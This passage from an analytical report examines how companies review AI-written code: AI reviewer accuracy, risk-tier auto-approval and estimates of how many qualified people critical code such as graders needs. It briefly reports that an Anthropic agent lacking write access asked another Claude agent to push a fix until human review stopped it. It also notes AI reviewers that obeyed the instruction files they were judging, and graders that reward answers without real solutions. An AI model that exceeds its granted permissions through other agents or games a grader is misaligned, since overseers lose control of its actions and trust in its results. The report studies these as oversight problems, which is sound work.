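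The average active developer at the company went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, and the median length of a change grew from 35 lines to 61.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that point, relative to colleagues in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels raised a developer's output by 46%. The full doubling of output also includes the effect of company-wide trends.

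The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table gives the shares that the researchers report, and its last two columns convert them into numbers of changes for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Changes before | Changes by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
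| At least one human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before because there were more reviewers, and the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month. But the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of a much larger total.

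A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. But the delays suggest that reviewers' attention was scarce. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes that humans reviewed with comments took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up mainly by sending a smaller share of changes through this kind of review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

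AI-written changes also took more of people's time. After their first human review, they took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew 9% more human comments. They did not need more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Neither study suggests that AI-written code is quicker to review.

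Other companies have faced the same pressure. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

### What a flat revert rate can't show

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly at this company. The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, they opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been generally busier. These results are useful evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

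A revert happens only after someone notices the harm, and developers often write a fix instead. A fault that nobody notices, such as the one that sent Claude's reasoning to the grader, looks the same in these figures as good code. The figures also leave out the damage from outages and the gradual harm from code that becomes harder to change.

Growth in the number of pull requests can also hide a problem. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, but their share of all pull requests fell because total pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The share of pull requests merged stayed roughly stable, but this is weak evidence of quality because the company changed the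 steps required before merging.

### How Anthropic reviews code that Claude wrote

Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes about 80% of the code they merge. These figures come from *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer.

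When someone opens a pull request, several AI agents review it, each with a narrow task and information about past incidents. Clinton argues that separate agents don't share blind spots and can catch each other's mistakes. Static analysis tools also post warnings. Another round of tests checks rules that must always hold (for example, one user can never read another's data) and can trigger an additional human review.

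Anthropic sorts its codebase into risk tiers and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some entire codebases require human approval, but AI can approve changes elsewhere. The company logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. Until people trust a new AI reviewer, it runs in "shadow mode", in which it only posts comments for them to approve.

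This differs from the impression Anthropic gave in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a product that uses a team of AI reviewers, which Anthropic already ran on nearly every pull request. It said the tool would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". Both accounts could be accurate if the March statement described only the product and Anthropic used another system for automated approvals. But a customer who read the announcement would reasonably have concluded that a person approved every change at Anthropic, which Clinton's account shows is no longer true. Clinton also writes that engineers own the final approval, which is hard to reconcile with people checking only a sample of approvals.

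InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar process on the Claude Code team, with layers of automated checks, AI reviews and human approval that depends on risk.

The evidence that this works comes from Anthropic, which sells the reviewing tool. It reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this measures comments rather than faults. Engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, though busy engineers might ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Clinton also estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Neither account gives the number of faults that the automated approvals have let through, which would be the most useful figure.

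A review with the commercial version takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. For a developer who opens 44 pull requests a month, the monthly cost is $660 to $1,100.

### OpenAI, Intercom and open-source projects

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. They argue that nobody should assume the systems writing the code are correct or trustworthy, so they treat automated review as one check among several, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions.

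The software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, according to Clinton. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a better measure than reverts because it affects users directly, but it also misses faults that nobody notices.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source projects' policies generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and require a human to be involved and accountable. However, it also cites studies in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review.

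### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects to test AI reviewers. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, people noticed it only afterwards. An AI reviewer succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

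The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. A model from February 2026 scored 47.7%, so the best score rose by 24 percentage points in about five months.

People found 50% of these bugs because of how the researchers built the collection, so the figure doesn't measure human skill. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people missed, which brings the combined total to 82.1%. This total assumes that the person and the AI review separately. In the 2024 experiment with planted faults, reviewers who started from a review by GPT-4 found no more faults than those who worked alone. A company that wants the full benefit of using both should probably have people read critical code before they see the AI's comments.

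The test leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't count false alarms. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from a large company's private codebases, partly because only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Most of the published faults in AI systems were also hard to see in a single change, so the private codebases may be the better guide for AI developers.

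The experiment also gives some indirect evidence on Anthropic's use of several reviewers. Using multiple agents improved performance by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while telling a single agent to explore the code more thoroughly improved it by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. This shows that adding reviewers can be an expensive way to find a few more bugs, but it doesn't show that Clinton is wrong, because the agents were not set up like Anthropic's.

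Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose Copilot tool ran the models in the main tests. They still conclude that people need to stay involved.

### Plausible patches that are wrong

Deciding whether to accept a change is harder than finding a bug among five comments. Shen and colleagues tested that decision on 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of the fixes were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

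Every combination accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes. The best, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong fixes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. It cost about 12 cents per review.

A reviewer like this is still worth having. Among all the Django fixes that passed the usual tests in the data the researchers drew on, 16.7% failed the stronger ones. If the reviewer accepts 45% of those and 94% of the rest, the share of wrong fixes among the ones it accepts is

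0.167 × 0.45 / (0.167 × 0.45 + 0.833 × 0.94) ≈ 8.8%.

It would therefore roughly halve the share of wrong fixes for a few cents per fix, but about one in 11 accepted fixes would still be wrong.

The 45% figure may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so accepting those fixes may have been reasonable. A Claude model made this judgement and no person confirmed it. Human reviewers would face the same difficulty, because they cannot check a change against an unwritten requirement either.

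Another, more worrying result suggests that wide knowledge may not make a model a better reviewer. Opus had apparently memorised many of the official fixes during training. When it seemed to rely on that memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong fixes, compared with 46% in other reviews. This may only be because the famous cases were also the harder ones.

### Instructions for AI agents

AI reviewers have done worst on files such as AGENTS.md, where developers tell an AI agent in ordinary language which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. Neither a compiler nor an ordinary test can check whether such a rule is wise. A chatbot's standing instructions are a similar kind of text.

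In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gathered 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files in 446 pull requests. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full codebase. Codex raised 1.3% of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together, the three raised 6.9%. The paper notes that single tools reached 20% to 32% in another test on ordinary source code.

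These percentages don't mean that a person is 25 times better, because an AI reviewer got credit only for making the same point as the human reviewer. About a third of the concerns were that the file had left something out, and two people asked what is missing from a document will often give different answers. A second human reviewer would probably have repeated only a minority of the first one's concerns. The test also didn't use the strongest models available.

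None of the AI reviewers raised any of the 38 concerns about things the file mentioned that never existed, such as a made-up command or folder. OpenCode once listed a file's folder structure as a strength, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist. Some agents also loaded the file they were reviewing as their own instructions and followed the rules they were supposed to judge. Developers could prevent this by giving the reviewer the file as plain text.

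People also did a poor job of reviewing standing instructions. Of 2,870 pull requests that changed files containing these instructions, 71.9% received no substantive review of them. Most of the pull requests also changed other files, and reviewers often commented only on those other files. Developers who put standing instructions in the critical tier should therefore require a separate pull request for changes to them.

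### The case for a person approving every change

If a model misunderstands the task when it writes a change, a similar model may accept the change because it misunderstands the task in the same way. A person can catch that mistake. The best AI reviewer in the bug test missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Engineers who have read the code are also better prepared to repair it during an outage.

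Human approval can also stop actions that nobody anticipated. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated outages and had permission to read logs, write documents and post messages, but not to change the running system. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent that could write code to push a fix, but a human review stopped this. Clinton concluded that companies have to restrict what agents can access, including other agents, and can't rely on instructions.

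The weakness in this position is that a company can require a person to click "approve" but can't be sure that the person read the code. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers had twice as many pull requests but commented on about the same number, so they approved most of the extra ones without comment. The rule gives real protection only if the company also limits how many changes it merges to what its reviewers can read, which would mean giving up some of the speed it bought the AI tools for.

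### The case for reading only the riskiest code

A company with too few reviewers should use them where a fault would do the most harm, as aviation and nuclear power do. If people stop reading routine changes, they have more time for the critical ones. Anthropic's tiers are based on the same reasoning.

It is hard to know which changes are risky before anyone has read them. The main example in Anthropic's March announcement is a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

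It is safer for people to set review tiers in advance, based on what each part of the code can affect, than to judge each change by how it looks. Anthropic does not always do this. It lets teams approve the security of their own projects at the planning stage if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. If Claude gives that rating to a risky launch, the project also skips the human check that might have caught the mistake.

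Rechecking a small random sample of the automated approvals leaves most faults undiscovered. Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 routine changes, of which 50 contain a serious fault. If people reread a random 5% and notice half of the faults in it, they can expect to find one or two of the 50. That may be enough to warn the company that its AI reviewers are missing faults, but it won't protect users from the rest. Sampling risky changes more heavily catches more of them, provided the company has judged the risks correctly.

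### The case for ending human reading

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH, argues in *The End of Code Review* that having AI write code and people approve it is a dead end. An AI can produce hundreds of lines that look right and pass the tests, so the reviewer approves them without real scrutiny. Review then delays changes while only appearing to make them safe. An AI reviewer can read the surrounding code, run the tests and examine every change with the same care at any hour. Monperrus wants several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. People would step in when the agents are unsure or when a change is high-risk, involves a new architecture, or falls under rules that make a named person legally responsible.

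The growth in silent approvals supports the first part of this argument, and the rapid improvement of AI reviewers supports the second. The agents in the bug test were also relatively better than people at finding severe bugs.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Monperrus says that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and cites the 2018 study of Google. But the median developer in that study spent 2.6 hours a week, about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. Monperrus also relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark on which AI agents fix real software problems, and reports that the best agents now solve more than 80% of them. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the passing fixes from the top 30 agents on the checked version of that benchmark. Some of the successes used to argue that people can stop reading code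 are therefore faulty fixes that a reviewer would need to catch.

Using several agents does not solve the problem either. Even counting an objection from any one of the three products, they would have raised only 6.9% of the concerns that people raised about instruction files.

Monperrus and the supporters of risk tiers agree that people should read high-risk code. They disagree mainly about routine changes, where the evidence already favours AI review over human approval without comment. The evidence does not favour AI review for a grader or a chatbot's instructions, because the reviewer has to know what the developers wanted the model to do, and the developers often have not written that down.

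## How many qualified reviewers would it take?

A change to critical code, such as a grader or a safety filter, needs at least two qualified reviewers besides its author. Reading a codebase of 6.5 million lines twice would take about 87 person-years, but reading the most dangerous 5% twice would take about four. Reviewing later changes can take more people than the first reading. Where AI writes most of the code, reading every change carefully once could take about one full-time reader per developer. All these figures are illustrative, and assuming a different reading speed or length of working year can change them several-fold.

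### Readers for one change

Suppose each reader finds a share *p* of the faults in a change, and one reader's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on what the others find. Then *n* readers together miss a share of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reader finds half of the faults, one reader misses 50%, two miss 25% and three miss 12.5%. The third reader works as long as the first but finds only a quarter as many new faults. To miss fewer than 5%, the developer would need five readers. Readers who know what to look for probably find between 30% and 60% each, so the developer could need anywhere from four to nine.

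The formula is too optimistic, because people tend to overlook the same things. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reader finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reader still finds 50% overall, but extra readers mostly find the easy faults again.

| Readers | Missed if all faults are equally hard to find | Missed if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
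| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |

Reviewers can also miss the same problem because they started from the same description. Four reviewers who trusted the engineer's description of the arithmetic grader might all check whether it accepts "1,250" but not whether it accepts a list of guesses.

Better instructions can therefore help more than extra readers. In the experiment with planted security faults, 3% of the developers who had no security instructions found one of the vulnerabilities, compared with about 46% of those told to look for security problems. By the formula, it would take about 20 uninstructed readers to match one instructed reader. A developer with two reviewers for a grader could ask one to look for ways to earn points without solving the problem, and the other to trace everything the program passes to the grader.

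### What experiments found about team size

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested team size on a real project in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. Developers at Lucent Technologies were writing about 55,000 new lines of code for a compiler to be used by the programmers of a telephone switch. Over 18 months they held 88 inspections, and for each one the researchers randomly chose a team of one, two or four reviewers, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Sometimes a second team inspected the same code.

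Pairs found as many defects per 1,000 lines of code as teams of four. Single reviewers found fewer, and the researchers stopped assigning them after seven inspections to avoid harming the project. Two people who worked in separate sessions did as well as two who worked as a team, and two separate pairs did no better than one team of four.

It isn't obvious why four reviewers did no better than two. Individuals in the larger teams found about as many defects while preparing as those in pairs, and the reviewers seldom found the same ones, so four people should have found more. The larger teams rejected a greater share of the reported issues in their meetings, and the researchers suggest that some of these may have been real defects. If so, a developer could find more defects with four reviewers by having someone check each person's list separately.

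The results also don't fit the simple formula with *p* = 0.5. If two readers each found half of the faults independently, a third of the faults they found between them would be on both lists. In the Lucent inspections, the median overlap was zero. Each reader may have been finding much less than half, but this is uncertain because a typical inspection covered about 300 lines and found only three or four faults, and nobody knew how many remained.

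Which people reviewed the code mattered more than how many did. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) examined why some of the 88 inspections found more defects than others. They could explain about half of the variation by the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether two particular reviewers out of the 11 were on the team. Some of the other reviewers raised few issues. Others raised many, but their colleagues rejected most of them or the issues concerned only readability.

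Most software teams have settled on a small number of reviewers without running experiments. In *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby and Bird compared projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google and found that a typical review involved two people besides the author. At Microsoft, authors usually invited three or four people, but only two took part. Additional active reviewers led to only slightly more comments and did not add rounds of revision. Rigby and Bird conclude that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects, but these projects did not reliably record defects. Their data show how much reviewing busy teams are willing to do for ordinary changes, which may be too little for a change that could remove a safety limit.

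Two reviewers are therefore a sensible minimum for critical code, and the evidence for adding a third or fourth is weak unless that person knows something the first two don't.

### Rules that require two people

Some organisations require two people for a different reason, to stop one person from changing the software alone. SLSA is a public framework of security levels that helps organisations protect software from tampering. At the strictest level of its *Source* requirements, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch, a version of the code that people can change only under set rules. An early draft, SLSA's *Requirements*, also required two-person review only at the top level.

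This kind of rule works only if the software enforces it, as the unreviewed change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 showed.

A two-person rule protects less well against honest mistakes, because two people can approve a change without reading it. Organisations also need to decide whether the author counts as one of the two. If so, only one colleague has to approve the change, which is reasonable when the author wrote the code and understands it. But when an AI tool wrote the code, the engineer who submits it may have read only a summary. That engineer and one hurried colleague could then satisfy the rule without either of them reading the code. For critical code, organisations should count only people who have read it, and exclude the person who asked for the change.

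### Estimating what the readers missed

Two readers who work separately can use the overlap between their lists of faults to estimate how many they both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations, according to *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*. A biologist marks and releases some fish, then counts how many in a second catch have marks. Researchers first applied the method to software inspections in 1992, as Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) recount in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

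Suppose the first reader finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader found 10 of the first reader's 20, or half. If the second reader also found half of all the faults, the total is twice 15, or 30. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two readers found and *m* is the number on both lists. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain.

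The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the readers work independently. The first assumption fails for a program with 100 faults, half easy to find and half hard, as in the table above. Each reader finds 50 faults on average, and 41 of them are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 61. The readers have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that only two remain, when 41 do.

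Researchers have found the same bias in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam say in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because its assumptions don't fully hold for software. They propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

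Many of the studies that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed recommend a version of the method that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, people multiply the number of faults found by only one reader by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of readers, and add the result to the number of different faults found. For the program with 100 faults, this would give about 68 with two readers and 78 with four, which is better but still too low. Ahrefors and colleagues also found that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and had little experience applying it.

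The method can also fail when the readers' lists overlap too little. If the lists share no defects, the basic formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues decided not to use capture-recapture at Lucent, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. If a developer tells one reader to look for security problems and another to check the arithmetic, the overlap will also be small, and the estimate may be much too high.

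When two people review the code with the same instructions, a large estimate is a good reason to keep reading, but a small estimate does little to justify stopping.

### A first reading of a whole codebase

For a whole codebase, the time needed is

person-years = lines × readers ÷ (lines per hour × reading hours per year).

The company that doubled its output with AI tools has a codebase of realistic size for this estimate. The codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, according to He and colleagues. The company makes customer-support software, so its code is only a stand-in for an AI developer's.

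A reasonable speed is 150 lines an hour. IBM's inspectors used this rate in meetings, and reviewers at Lucent generally covered at most 300 lines in up to two hours. A reader could spend about four and a half hours a day on careful reading for 220 days a year, which makes roughly 1,000 hours. The rest of the working day would go to discussing findings, writing them up and running tests. One reader would then need

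6,500,000 × 1 ÷ (150 × 1,000) ≈ 43 person-years.

The next table varies these assumptions.

| Change from the first row | Person-years |
|---|---|
| One reader, all 6.5 million lines, 150 lines an hour, 1,000 hours a year | 43 |
| Two readers | 87 |
| 125 lines an hour | 52 |
| 400 lines an hour | 16 |
| 600 reading hours a year | 72 |
| 1,400 reading hours a year | 31 |
| 4 million lines | 27 |
| Two readers, most critical 20% only | 17 |
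| Two readers, most critical 5% only | 4.3 |

If one person reads everything at the fastest speed for 1,400 hours a year, the total falls to about 12 person-years. If two people read everything at the slowest speed for 600 hours a year each, it rises to 173. The share of the code that people read makes the largest difference, so most of the saving comes from sorting the code into risk tiers.

The Lucent inspections, which used teams of different sizes, took a median of 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, including meetings and the time of the code's author. At that rate, inspecting 6.5 million lines would take about 143 person-years, and inspecting the critical 5% would take about seven. The formula may therefore underestimate the time needed when reviewers meet to discuss what they found.

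Sorting the code also takes time. Somebody has to check that nothing in the other 95% can bypass the critical part, as the outdated code that changed Grok's instructions did. Skimming the remaining 6.2 million lines at 1,000 lines an hour, slowly enough to see roughly what each file does but too fast to find its faults, would take about six person-years. That is more time than two careful readings of the critical code would take. Tools that list which programs call a critical function could reduce this work.

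The same number of person-years requires more people when the deadline is shorter. If the developer wants two readings of the critical 5% within three months, it needs about 17 full-time readers. If those readers are outsiders who spend the first half of that time learning the system, it needs about 35. Both numbers are well below the 260 people who worked on the Space Shuttle's 420,000 lines of flight software, although those people also wrote the code.

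### Keeping up with the changes

A first reading starts to go out of date as soon as someone merges another change. The same company's developers opened 196,212 pull requests in 28 months, or about 7,000 a month. The median AI-written change was 66 lines long. If every change had that length, one reading of each would take

7,000 × 66 × 12 ÷ (150 × 1,000) ≈ 37 full-time readers.

This estimate is probably too low, because a few very long changes add a lot of reading but barely affect the median. In April 2026, the average developer changed 12,505 lines in about 43 pull requests, or 288 lines per pull request. At that average, the company would need about 161 readers. The researchers calculated the average after reducing the line counts of the very longest changes.

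But 161 may be too high. At 288 lines each, 7,000 changes affect about 2 million lines a month, yet the codebase grew by only 2.5 million lines over the period. Many of the changed lines probably replaced or deleted older ones, or belonged to files that a program had generated, and people can read some of those quickly. An average month would therefore probably take between 37 and 161 reviewers. April 2026 would have taken more, because the company produced more pull requests than usual.

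AI has increased the number of readers needed per developer. At 12,505 lines a month, one developer changes about 150,000 lines a year, which takes one person 1,000 hours to read, so every developer would need a full-time reader. In early 2025, before the company set its target, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month, so one reader could keep up with about 2.4 developers.

Ordinary code review involves far less reading than this. The median developer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing in the study of 2014 to 2016, or about 120 hours a year. Eight such developers would together provide as many hours as one full-time reader. A company that relied on this amount of review could carefully read only about an eighth of its changed lines, which may help explain why many approvals came without a comment.

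Large organisations have inspected a lot of code before. A typical release of the software for Lucent's telephone switch had about half a million new or changed lines and could require roughly 1,500 inspections, each with at least four participants. But the company with AI tools changed that much code roughly every one to five weeks, depending on which average is more accurate. The inspections for Lucent's compiler also caused delays, with a median wait of 10.5 working days between the request and the meeting.

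If 5% of the changes affect critical code and two people read each one, the company needs between 4 and 16 full-time readers. It would need about 8 if each reader spent an hour on each of the 350 critical changes a month, including time to study the surrounding code. A developer could reduce these numbers by keeping critical code short, putting it in separate files and changing it less often. That would also make it harder for an AI tool to alter a permission check while working on something else.

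### What "qualified" means

A reviewer of training code has to understand machine learning well enough to predict what a model would learn from a particular score. Someone who knows the programming language well but not machine learning could miss most of the faults that matter in an AI system. They might have mistaken the reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment for harmless tidying, and they might think a grader that accepts any correct number is lenient instead of broken.

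Security reviewers need a different habit, which is to ask how someone could get around each restriction. For an AI agent, that includes asking what the agent itself could do with its permissions and tools. The network fault in Anthropic's test environments was a natural thing for a security specialist to look for, even one who knew little about how Claude was trained.

It is harder to hire people who already know the particular codebase. Rigby, German and colleagues found in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* that reviewers on these projects were experts who concentrated on changes in their own area. A reviewer who remembers why a workaround exists can ask what other problems it might be hiding before a colleague removes it.

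The reviewer, or someone the reviewer can ask, also has to know the field where people will use the system. A program that checks who qualifies for a benefit may follow its specification and still refuse people who are entitled to it. A programmer who doesn't know the law is unlikely to notice this.

Finally, the reviewer should be independent, which means at a minimum that they didn't write the change and their pay doesn't depend on releasing it on time. Independent reviewers who also know the codebase well are hard to find, because the people who know it best usually work on it. Lucent compromised with a pool of six developers from the compiler project and five from other projects, all of whom had worked at the company for at least five years. An AI developer could pair a reviewer from the team that owns a grader with one from another part of the company, and bring in an outsider for the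 yearly audit.

Few people will have every kind of knowledge. If one engineer in five had each of the four kinds, and having one didn't make the others more likely, only one in 625 would have all four. A developer should therefore look for a team that covers all four together. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for outside audits. If no organisation has enough expertise alone, several could form a consortium or subcontract parts of the work.

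Job titles and years of experience are weak evidence that someone is good at finding faults. All 11 of Lucent's regular reviewers had similar backgrounds and training in inspection, yet their results differed greatly. A developer could choose reviewers better by planting known faults in a copy of the code and seeing who finds them. This would also give the developer an estimate of *p* for its own reviewers, rather than one taken from experiments on other programs. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, or the test would mainly identify people who are good at finding obvious mistakes.

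### Where the reviewers would come from

A reliable count of people who could do this work is hard to find. Government AI institutes and independent evaluation organisations employ people who understand AI models, but much of their work is testing how models behave, and a good tester may have little experience of reading serving code. Analysts at NASA's verification programme in West Virginia specialise in checking other people's software, but that software mostly controls space missions. The total staff of these organisations would therefore overstate the number of available reviewers.

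A company also has no widely accepted qualification to look for when it hires an AI auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. An endorsement would be useful for code checks if it required people to find faults in real training code. California's new register will hold auditors to standards of independence and integrity, but these don't ensure that an auditor can find a fault such as a reversed sign.

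Reviewing the most critical code would not take very many people. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord has 325,000 lines of critical code, as in the example. Reading all of it twice would take 26 person-years. Reading every critical change twice would take another 22 to 97 full-time people, depending on the average length of a change. The six companies together employ many times that number of engineers, so the difficulty is finding people with the right knowledge and giving them the time and authority to do the work.

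If employees reviewed the changes, outside auditors could read the critical code once a year and recheck a tenth of the critical changes. This would take about 28 to 36 full-time auditors across all six companies. If 20% of the code were critical instead of 5%, the work would take about four times as many.
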